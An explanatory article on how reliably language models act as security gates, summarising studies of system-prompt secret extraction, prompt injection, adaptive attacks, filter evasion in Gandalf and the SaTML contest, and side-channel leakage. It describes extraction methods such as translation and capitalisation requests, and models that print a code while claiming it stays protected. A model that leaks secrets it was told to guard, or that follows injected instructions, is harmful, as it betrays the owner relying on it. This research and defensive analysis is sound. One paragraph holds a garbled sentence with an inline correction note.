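# Language models as security gates: how reliably they keep secrets, check passwords and approve actions

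## What a security gate does and what changes when a language model is the gate

A security gate is the part of a computer system that grants or refuses a request. For example, it lets a customer into a bank account or keeps a visitor from opening a file. Most gates are ordinary code, but some applications now leave the decision to a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. In the simplest case, a developer writes a secret code into a chatbot's instructions and tells it never to reveal the code. Strangers then chat with it, and whether they get the code depends on what the model happens to write.

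Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested this case on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk the code out of each model, and succeeded with 296. A model counted as leaking after a single disclosure, so the figure does not measure how often any of the models would leak to an ordinary user.

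The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that an application's owner gives the model before the user's messages. A *model gate* is a gate whose decision is the output of a language model. A *deterministic check* is a test in ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Authentication, authorisation and two kinds of error

Authentication establishes that someone is who they claim to be. According to the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people do this by proving that they control something tied to their account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Authorisation determines what an identified person or program may see or do. A system can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a hospital's software may correctly identify which nurse has logged in and still show her a payroll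 file that nurses shouldn't see.

A gate can err in two directions. In a *false accept* it grants a request that it should have refused. In a *false reject* it refuses a request that it should have granted. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false accept rate = wrongful requests granted ÷ all wrongful requests
- false reject rate = rightful requests refused ÷ all rightful requests

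Neither a gate's false accept rate nor its false reject rate means much without the other, because refusing everybody brings the first to zero and admitting everybody brings the second to zero.

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 scenarios, each with a password, a piece of confidential information and two requests. The rightful request gives the correct password, and the wrongful one leaves it out or gets it wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disclosed nothing in response to the 500 wrongful requests, but it handled only 83.4% of the rightful ones correctly. Qwen-3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights, served 95% of the rightful requests but mishandled more than a third of the wrongful ones, mostly by printing the password.

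A program scored each reply by searching for the exact text of the secret, so some of GPT-4o's failures on rightful requests may be paraphrases of the information rather than refusals. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of request is too large to ignore in a security gate.

Fingerprint readers and face recognition have had the same problem for decades, and their standards specify both error rates. In its July 2025 guidelines, NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The limit for turning away the right person is 500 times looser because that person can usually try again or use another method. A biometric system accepts a measurement that is close enough to a stored reference, so its designers can trade one error against the other by moving the threshold. A model gate that answers in words has no threshold to move. Its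 owner can reword the instructions, but then has to measure both rates again to see the effect.

Testers measure the false match rate with "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate the account holder. The rate therefore does not account for deliberate impersonation. For this reason, among others, NIST says the rate does not give enough confidence by itself.

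### Four jobs for a model gate

In the OpenRouter test, the model's job is *withholding a secret* that is in its system prompt and that no user is entitled to. Developers also put secrets in system prompts outside the laboratory. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite guidance against putting access keys and database credentials there, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that lists common software weaknesses.

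A gate that *checks a credential* must also let the right people in. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) built an online game, *Tensor Trust*, around this job. Each player had a bank balance guarded by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed instructions the player wrote. The model was supposed to reply "access granted" only to someone who entered the player's secret code. Anyone else who got it to say those words took part of the balance. The designers used a code instead of asking players to keep everyone out because real applications have to process inputs, and a model that always refuses is useless. Their benchmark therefore scores a model both on the attacks it withstands and on the correct codes it accepts.

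In *applying an access policy*, the model decides whether a particular person may see a particular thing. This is authorisation, whereas checking a credential is authentication. For example, a policy might let ward nurses read the charts of patients on their own ward. Ordinary code may already have established who is asking, but the model still has to work out how the rule applies to a nurse who is covering a colleague's shift on the neighbouring ward.

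*Approving an action* is also authorisation, but the decision makes something happen, such as a payment going out or a job applicant moving on to an interview. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiting system in which a model scores each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. In a well-known real case from 2023, a customer got the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville to accept one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe. The vendor withdrew the bot.

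| Job | What the model decides | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a secret | Whether a reply may contain the secret | The reply discloses it | The model refuses a harmless question that comes near the secret |
| Checking a credential | Whether the user has supplied the right code | Someone without the code gets in | Someone with the code stays out |
| Applying an access policy | Whether this person may see this item | The person sees an item that the policy closes to them | The person cannot see an item that the policy opens to them |
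| Approving an action | Whether a step may go ahead | A forbidden action runs | A legitimate action stops |

### How a request reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chat software displays the system prompt, the user's message and the reply separately, but a template joins them into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes them, with special tokens marking who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, that mark the user's turns with entirely different tokens. Developers choose a format and train the model on conversations written in it, and the model learns from those examples how text in each role usually affects the reply. The labels "system" and "user" are conventions learned in training, and they don't keep the text in one role separate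 from the text in another.

David C contrasts this with databases. In an SQL injection attack (SQL is the language programs use to query databases), someone types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. This method can't be applied to a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from everything that came before and doesn't treat instructions and data separately.

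NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, identifies the same cause: the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It calls this flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees about the mechanism but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally good fix. His caution seems right, because nobody has yet produced the equivalent of a parameterised query inside a language model.

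Models respond to role labels, and training can strengthen the response, but the labels compete with other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several models to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They found that the way the text sounds affects the assigned role more than its label does. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

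The reply also depends on chance. For each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same request should get the same reply every time. In practice it often does not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the load on the server. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the rounding, and a small difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Toyer and colleagues ran their game at temperature zero and still found that players sometimes had to enter a correct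 code several times, or reword it, before the model let them in.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting in. If a gate wrongly grants one attempt in a thousand and attempts are independent, someone who tries a thousand times gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. NIST's biometric rules limit this risk by counting failures. A system without a detector for fakes must disable the biometric after at most 50 consecutive failed attempts. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an impostor has about a 0.5% chance of success in 50 attempts. A chatbot that answers every message without counting suspicious ones lacks this protection.

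Thinking Machines also shows how to remove the variation, so an owner could in principle run a model gate that gives the same answer every time it gets the same input. That would help with testing, but the owner would still have no rule for predicting which inputs get in, and an attacker who is refused can always change a word and try again.

### Prompt injection and the adaptive attacker

Prompt injection is text from a user or document that makes the model depart from its owner's instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues define a successful injection as one that makes the model carry out a task introduced by the attacker's text instead of the task the owner set. The attacker's task need not be harmful. In their illustration, an assistant meant to summarise a book writes a cheesecake recipe instead. In *direct* injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In *indirect* injection, the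 attacker plants it in material that the model will process later, such as a web page, an email or the CV in David C's example, and may never use the application.

How often injection works depends heavily on whether the attacker is *adaptive*, meaning that they change their attempts in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only tests against adaptive attackers with ample resources show fairly how well a defence works. They tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Those rates came from tests using fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were not designed for the defence. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, they got past most of the 12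 more than 90% of the time. For two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attacks to above 95% with an adaptive search.

A low score on a fixed list of attacks is thus much like a biometric false match rate. It is accurate for people who make no special effort to get past the gate, but it poorly predicts how often people who do make an effort will succeed.

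Newer models have not removed the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026)

[Correction: the last sentence above, beginning "*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*", came out garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph continues as follows.]

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held checked the model's replies in application code, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defending models become less resistant as the attacking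 model becomes more capable. With 25 queries to the defending model, however, one automated attacker in that study found successful injections in only 6 of 80 scenarios. Any report of a model gate's false accept rate therefore needs to describe the attacker, including how many tries they had.

### Three ways a gate can fail

Toyer and colleagues separate two ways an attacker can defeat the gate. In prompt hijacking, the attacker gets the model to print "access granted" without any code. In prompt extraction, the attacker first gets the model to disclose enough to work out the code, then enters it as the rightful owner would. Because the model is right to accept the correct code, a test that scored only the accept-or-refuse decision would miss the extraction.

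The gate can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. It may fail to serve a user who gives the right password, or reveal the password to someone who mistypes it. Sam and colleagues found both kinds of error in tests with plain requests. LLaMA-3 3B, a small model from Meta, correctly served only 36.8% of the requests that contained the right password. Qwen-3 4B printed the password in 36% of its replies to requests that lacked it.

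Finally, the system may never consult the gate. A record that a model guards in one place may be open through a search tool or a log file somewhere else. Sam and colleagues found that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning often contains confidential information, so an application that displays it can disclose a secret even when the final answer withholds it. If an AI agent's instructions require it to ask for approval before a payment, the agent itself decides whether to ask, and even an approving model with perfect judgement can't stop a payment it is never asked about. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model writes. Error rates don't show when the gate was skipped, because testers compute them only from requests that reached it. To find these gaps, an engineer has to trace every route to the record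 or the action.

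## Keeping a secret that is written in the model's instructions

Withholding a secret is hard for a model because the owner keeps the secret in the system prompt, which is part of the text the model uses to produce every reply. In other respects, this looks like the simplest of the four jobs. The model has no password to check and no policy to interpret, and since no user is entitled to the secret, the right reply always leaves it out.

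### Why the system prompt exposes a secret

A language model keeps no record of a chat between messages, so the application has to send it the whole conversation each time, starting with the system prompt. The software behind the OpenRouter audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, for example, sends the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message with each request. The model therefore processes the secret again on every turn, even when the user asks about something else.

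A secret in a model's instructions can affect any word of the reply. When the model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention lets every earlier token contribute, some much more than others. Training can make the model very unlikely to print the secret, but the secret can still influence what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) hypothesize that a model that must not write "violin" has to attend to that word to avoid it, much as a person has to think of something in order to avoid it, and that this can affect the rest of what the model writes. Their experiments measured the writing, not the attention inside the models.

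Instructing the model to protect the secret doesn't prevent leaks either. A programmer can write server software that never sends out a particular value, but the owner of a system prompt can only add another instruction, which a user's request may override. The audit's system prompt prohibited revealing the code to anyone, including through translation, riddles or games, and prohibited confirming or denying guesses. The attacker still began with translation requests and got the code from 116 models. The attacker doesn't have to ask for the code directly, because translation is a familiar task and the code is part of the text to be translated.

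### Verbatim, altered and partial disclosure

In *verbatim* disclosure, the reply contains the secret character for character. This is the easiest kind to count, and it can happen in the middle of a refusal. In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano declined a request but wrote out the code it said it could not reveal. MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model, identified another request as a prompt injection and said the code remained protected, but printed it twice in the same reply. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the code while explaining why it should not. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted all of these as disclosures, which is right for a security test because the attacker gets the code regardless of the surrounding text.

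*Altered* disclosure gives the secret in a form that a reader can convert back, such as capitals, a cipher or a paraphrase. A program that searches for the exact text misses it. The alteration may lose some information without protecting much. The audit's code contained 14 letters, so someone who sees it in capitals has 2^14, or 16,384, combinations of upper and lower case to try. A program can easily try them all if the lock allows that many attempts. When the secret is a fact, such as a diagnosis or the highest price a buyer will pay, a paraphrase reveals all of it.

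Partial leakage narrows down what a secret could be without fully revealing it. Revealing the first digit of a four-digit PIN, for example, cuts the candidates from 10,000 to 1,000. A model can partially leak a secret by giving a hint, by confirming or rejecting a guess, or even by its choice of subject when nobody has asked about the secret. Most published tests count only verbatim disclosure, so their results are a lower bound on total leakage.

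### The audit of 363 models

NEVAN, an audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, covered nearly everything in OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026, which came to 363 entries, excluding duplicates and versions that cannot chat. Earlier studies built on similar games, including Gandalf and the 2024 SaTML competition, covered between two and ten models each.

Every model got the same system prompt and the same secret code. The attacking agent was OpenCode, which normally writes software, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Software between the agent and the models replaced the code with a placeholder and reported only whether an attempt had succeeded, so the agent never saw the code and could not reuse it on the next model.

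The code came out of 296 models. Another 50 answered the agent but never disclosed it. The remaining 17 could not take part, for example because they handled only audio or required proof of age. This gives two rates:

- share of all entries: 296 ÷ 363 = 82%
- share of testable entries: 296 ÷ 346 = 86%

The second rate is the better summary, because the 17 entries provide no evidence either way. The agent also got the code from four models released after the catalogue date. Some of the paper's breakdowns include these four models, which brings the total to 300, but they don't belong in either rate.

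The attacker worked in stages and dropped each model from the list once it had disclosed the code. Ready-made requests, such as those to translate, paraphrase or annotate the system prompt, got 234 models to disclose the code, 213 of them after a single message. A search of the research literature led to two more disclosures. The agent then ran alone for about five and a half hours and added 59, mostly with translation and paraphrase tasks in other languages. Finally, the researcher steered the agent through a dozen more families of attack, which by the paper's counts produced one more disclosure in about 2,700 conversations.

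The catalogue thus splits quite sharply. About two thirds of the testable models gave up the code to requests that needed no ingenuity, while 50 withstood everything this attacker tried. Of these 50 entries, 25 are OpenAI's, five are Anthropic's, five are Google's and two are xAI's. Many of the newest flagship models are among them, and their older relatives mostly are not:

| Developer | Disclosed the code | Did not disclose it |
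|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

Newer versions were not always better at keeping the code. GPT-5 kept it, but GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 disclosed it, and then every OpenAI model from GPT-5.5 onwards kept it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus kept the code in its February 2026 version but disclosed it in the April version. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro kept it, but a faster variant of the same model did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the audit did not repeat its attempts and a model's replies vary from one try to the next. Either way,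 an owner who has tested one version cannot assume that the next will do as well.

A model was counted among the 296 if it disclosed the code even once, and a failure to extract the code shows only that those attempts failed. The counts for each kind of request are not comparable, because later methods were tried only on the models that remained after earlier ones. For instance, French accounts for 119 of the 300 disclosures, but the agent tried French first.

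The code was also a random string with no meaning. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might guard something differently if the system prompt described it as a credit card number or a patient's record. That could make real secrets safer than the code. But a patient's record can also leak through paraphrase and allusion, which is hardly possible with a random string.

The catalogue counts a small role-play model and a flagship once each, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to the share of real chats in which a secret would be at risk. The paper also describes its test as an exact match, but the program apparently ignored case for one kind of request, which is credited with getting the code from 21 models. That request asked for the code in capitals, and the published example of its success shows only capitals. Without those 21 models, the total would fall to 275, which is still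 76% of the catalogue.

### System prompts in OpenAI's app store

Unlike the made-up secret in NEVAN, the instructions of custom GPTs are real. Custom GPTs are chatbots that people build on OpenAI's models, mainly by writing a system prompt, and publish in the company's store. For many of them, the system prompt is most of the product, so anyone who extracts it can copy the app.

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* reported in 2023 that most of the apps it tested revealed their system prompts almost in full. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a much larger scale.

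Researchers drew a random 5% from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and found 14,904 of them still in the store. An automated program sent the apps one fixed request for each of seven kinds of attack. The share of apps that disclosed their system prompts is 92.2% in the paper's abstract and 92.9% in its results section.

Neither figure covers all 14,904 apps. The study's counts by category add up to about 4,318 leaking apps out of 4,648 tested, which gives the 92.9%. The number tested is smaller largely because the study tested only 200 apps from each of the two categories for miscellaneous and unsorted apps. The sample is still large, and the leak rate varied little between categories, from 89% for image generators to 95% for programming tools.

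It is less clear what the figure measures, because many builders may never have asked the model to keep its instructions private, in which case printing them broke no rule. The study is therefore better evidence that anyone could get system prompts in the store by asking than that models failed to keep secrets. Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried the same request on eight OpenAI models without customisation, and none leaked. They take this as a sign that customisation weakens a model's defences, but an uncustomised model has no builder's instructions to leak.

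The results are also dated, because the study, like *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, largely concerns apps from the store's first months. When the researchers asked the most and least resistant apps which model they ran on, those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Both groups gave these answers, so Ogundoyin and colleagues credit the builders' own precautions for the difference in resistance. But in a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues summarise, 52 of 100 popular apps in the store revealed their system prompts despite such protections.

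### Leakage through refusals and hints

A model that never states a code in its replies can still leak information about it through refusals. MiMo V2.6 Pro is one of the 50 models that never disclosed the code in the audit. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave it a harmless copying task 20 times, and it complied every time. When the text to be copied included a three-character fragment of the code, it refused 8 times out of 20. In the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. For the first two models, a refusal was evidence about the code. The researchers tested only one fragment and do not report recovering a full code this way, so the result shows a leak but not how much of the code an attacker could recover.

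Hints are harder to control, because a useful hint has to carry some information. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, studied this with a party game called The Chameleon. Three of the four players know which of 16 listed words is the secret. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, and then all of them vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick the right player, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret and wins if the guess is correct. The three insiders therefore have to show one another that they know the word without showing the chameleon what it is. Their chance of winning is:

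P(insiders win) = P(they identify the chameleon) × P(the chameleon then guesses wrong)

GPT-5 insiders identified a GPT-5 chameleon in 64% of 100 games but won none of them, because the chameleon guessed the word every time. When each of the other five models played against itself, the insiders won between 2% and 11% of games. All six models would have done better as insiders by ignoring the secret, since insiders who say nothing informative and always vote for the same position win 23% of games (1/4 × 15/16). In a separate check with GPT-4.1, the first insider's hint alone let the chameleon name the word about 85% of the time, compared with 6% by random guessing.

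Karabag and colleagues prove that insiders can do better than the 23% by agreeing beforehand on a code in which each hint rules out a fixed number of words. With four players and a list of 15 words, such a code guarantees a win rate of at least 33%. Models have no such agreement, and telling them to be cryptic helped little. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, this instruction cut the chameleon's correct guesses from 86% to 68% but raised the insiders' wins only from 6% to 7%. Directly adjusting the model's internal activity worked better, cutting correct guesses to 48% and raising wins to 11%.

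A model gate has an easier task than a Chameleon player because it can refuse to give any hints. The game is more like the task of a chatbot that has to discuss a subject while keeping something about it secret, such as one that negotiates a purchase without revealing its top price.

### Leakage through ordinary answers

Holtzman and West gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story on any subject. The word never appeared in any story. A second copy of the model was then given two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. For stories by Llama 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, the second copy picked correctly 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One story written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. Opus 4.6 also named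 the exact word in 14 of 30 trials when it had up to 20 guesses and no list to choose from.

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, pushed the stories away from the word's meaning. A model with the secret "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. The reader tended to pick the wrong story, and with Opus 4.6 it was right only 25% of the time. Someone who knew about this tendency could reverse the reader's answers and be right 75% of the time. But the instruction made the word much harder to name outright. Across the seven models, correct free guesses fell from 45 out of 210 to 2.

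Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret words. Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a reply that doesn't change with the secret cannot reveal it. Stories leave the model many choices of setting, character and image, and the secret can influence any of them. A customer service bot that answers from a narrow set of replies probably leaks less than stories do, although Holtzman and West tested only creative writing and single-word secrets.

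A model can leak a secret number through its replies without any reader noticing. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a number secret. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made ordinary requests, some for lists of numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from the replies. It recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% of the secrets from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the best results from many combinations of request and method. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

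The likely cause is avoidance. A model that picks two-digit numbers evenly would write each of them 1% of the time. If it avoids the secret, that number turns up too rarely, and the gap points to it. Fairoze and colleagues measure the effect as:

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

On a scale from 0 (no avoidance) to 1 (the secret never appears), Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it wrote the protected number at a little over a third of the chance rate. When the researchers put several numbers in the system prompt and protected only one, they could recover only that one. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, but this pattern comes mostly from the gap between models that leak a lot and two that hardly leak.

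More forceful instructions can therefore make a secret easier to recover. The method recovered 5% of the digits from Opus 4.6 when the model had a terse instruction to protect the number, which is no better than guessing, and 64% when it had a long and emphatic policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely under every wording.

How well a model resists direct extraction doesn't predict how well it avoids leaking a secret through its ordinary answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the 16-character code secret throughout the NEVAN audit, but its ordinary answers revealed two-digit secrets every time. GPT-5.4 nano disclosed the code in the audit, but was one of the two models that leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits.

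The statistical attack is harder to carry out than a translation request. The attacker needs to know which model the application uses and how long the secret is, and has to train a decoder on that model beforehand. The attack also works less well on longer secrets. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by guessing. A long random code is therefore much safer from this attack than a PIN, although most of the models in the audit would have printed the long code on request.

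## Adding filters before and after the model

Instructions alone rarely keep a secret from a persistent attacker, so developers often add *filters*, which are separate checks on the model's input or output. In a system with both kinds, an input filter first examines the user's message and may block it. If the message gets through, the model writes a reply under its owner's instructions. An output filter then examines the reply and may replace it with a refusal before the user sees it.

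String filters are a few lines of ordinary code that search for particular words or characters. Model filters use a second language model, or a smaller classifier, to check whether the text looks like an attack or a leak.

### What each layer catches and misses

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, adds these layers one at a time. Players try to get a password out of a chatbot, and each level has a different defence. Lakera explained how the original seven levels worked soon after the game opened in May 2023.

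One level had a string filter on the input, which blocked any message containing "password" or "secret". It stopped blunt requests, but players got past it by using an abbreviation or another language. A later level used a language model as the input filter, to check whether the player was asking about the password at all. It caught foreign-language questions but missed indirect references, and Lakera was surprised at how easily players beat it. Any input filter also runs before the model replies, so it misses a harmless-looking message that makes the model leak.

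The model's instructions are the next layer. They make it refuse most direct requests for the secret, but it often reveals the secret when a request presents doing so as part of another task.

A string filter on the output searches the reply for the password. It catches any verbatim disclosure, however the user obtained it. It would have stopped nearly all the disclosures that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted, although their attacker would then have tried something else. It misses altered disclosures, such as a password that the model spells out with hyphens, encodes or describes. The developer can add variants to the search but can't list them all. The filter also needs a fixed string to look for, so it suits an access key much better than a medical diagnosis.

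A model filter on the output can recognise many of these alterations. Lakera's version received the user's message and the reply together and checked whether the password had leaked. It still missed some descriptions of the password's meaning. Because it checked each exchange separately, a player could also get past it by asking for half of the password in each of two messages. The seventh level combined string and model filters on both sides, and according to Lakera, 8% of players got past it.

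### The 2024 SaTML competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which some teams built layered gates and others attacked them. SaTML is an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, both now several generations old.

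Each defence had to protect a random six-character secret in the system prompt. A team could write extra instructions for the model and two filters for its reply, a Python string filter and a model filter, each no longer than 512 characters. To rule out defences that refused everything, the organisers tested every entry on ordinary benchmark questions and excluded those that spoiled the model's answers. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted by 39 teams.

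The attacking teams could first practise on any defence as often as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored phase, the secret was fixed, each team had ten guesses per defence, and every extra chat lowered the team's score.

Attackers broke all 44 defences. According to the organisers' announcement, SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), many teams broke most of them, and the winning team broke every defence except its own. Yet only 5,461 of the 137,063 recorded chats, or 4%, ended with the right secret. Judging the defences by their success rate per chat therefore makes them look strong even though every one was broken. Attackers did better in longer chats, succeeding in about 3% of chats with a single message and 11% of chats with four to seven, based on counts from Debenedetti and colleagues.

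The organisers ranked the defences by how few teams broke them. All three winners put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys and used a string filter to remove the real secret and some simple variants of it. Two also changed the capitalisation of every reply, because an attacker needed the exact capitals to win. The winners made little use of model filters. One team had none, and another used its model filter only to restore normal capitals, because it made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions. The third thought adaptive attacks could get past its model filter and did not depend on it.

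Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions to protect the secret. Hestia, one of the winning teams, reported that GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade, but once it cooperated, it could follow elaborate instructions to disguise the secret and get it past the filters. Llama 2 gave in more easily but usually changed the secret only slightly, so the filters caught it. If Hestia is right, string filters become less useful as models become more capable, unless the models also get better at refusing.

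Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attackers are likely to evade filters even in this easy case, where the defender knows exactly which short string to protect. An attacker can keep trying against the same filter until something works. The researchers expect filtering to be even harder when the protected information is a topic or another customer's data.

Filters also gave information away. Some defences replied differently when the model's answer contained the true secret, so attackers could confirm a candidate without using one of their ten guesses. A string filter might similarly help attackers carry out the statistical attack by Fairoze and colleagues, which identifies a protected number because the model writes it too rarely. If the filter removes every reply containing the number, the number never appears.

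### Counting honest users as well as attackers

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned Lakera's game into a randomised experiment. They work for Lakera, which sells protection for applications built on language models. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, more than 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts. The software randomly assigned each player to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, and to one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot that discusses only wizards.

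Players first faced a chatbot with no protection, then one with a short instruction not to reveal the password. They then faced three stronger defences in random order. One added string filters on the message and the reply, one added a model filter, and one replaced the short instruction with a long, detailed one. The last level combined all of these.

The researchers score a defence by its value to the developer:

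V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Security, Q, is the share of attackers who never get the password. It equals one minus the false accept rate, counted per attacker instead of per request. Utility, R, is the share of honest users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing, or one minus the false reject rate. The developer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1, to set how much weight honest users get.

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so Pfister and colleagues had to get honest requests elsewhere. They took 1,000 ordinary ones from a public collection of chats and wrote 60 borderline ones, which were legitimate but close to the subject of passwords and codes. One asks for good ways to protect a password. The results for the general chatbot running on GPT-4 were as follows:

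| Defence | Attackers who failed | Average prompts per successful attacker | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and string filters | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and model filter | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

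Only players who had already beaten the other levels could try the combined defence, which may explain why it appears to stop fewer attackers than the long instruction alone. Those who beat it needed far more prompts. Pfister and colleagues also warn against ranking the types of defence from these figures, because they put more work into the long instruction than into the model filter.

According to the paper's text, only 2.9% of those who played the combined level on the general chatbot got through, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% success rate for attackers on GPT-4 in the table. The lower figure equals the share of players who won after clearing the three previous levels (0.7% ÷ 24.4%), so it probably includes people who stopped before trying the combined level.

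The string filters were responsible for most of the blocked messages from honest users, because they blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", including innocent questions about passwords. This would hardly matter for a recipe chatbot, but an IT help desk would turn away many legitimate users. The 26.3% is a rough figure because the borderline set is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%.

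### When security comes from refusing too much

No attacker beat the combined defence on the general chatbot with GPT-4o-mini, but the defence also refused 32% of the borderline requests.

To compare ways of combining defences, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session on the three intermediate levels and ran it against all three defences. They left out the summariser and any prompts that the short instruction had already stopped. A gate that refuses if any of the three defences refuses would block 87% of the attacks but serve 62% of the borderline requests. A gate that refuses only if all three refuse would serve 99% of the borderline requests but block 15% of the attacks.

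The better choice depends on λ. If security and utility count equally (λ = 0.5), the strict gate scores 0.75 and the lenient one 0.57. With λ = 0.75, the strict gate scores 0.68 and the lenient one 0.78. The researchers then searched every possible rule for combining the three answers and found one that scored 0.85 at λ = 0.75. Among other things, it admits requests that only the string filters flag. With λ = 0, honest users have no weight in the score, so the best gate refuses every request and scores a perfect 1. A developer who reports only the attacks blocked is in effect setting λ to 0.

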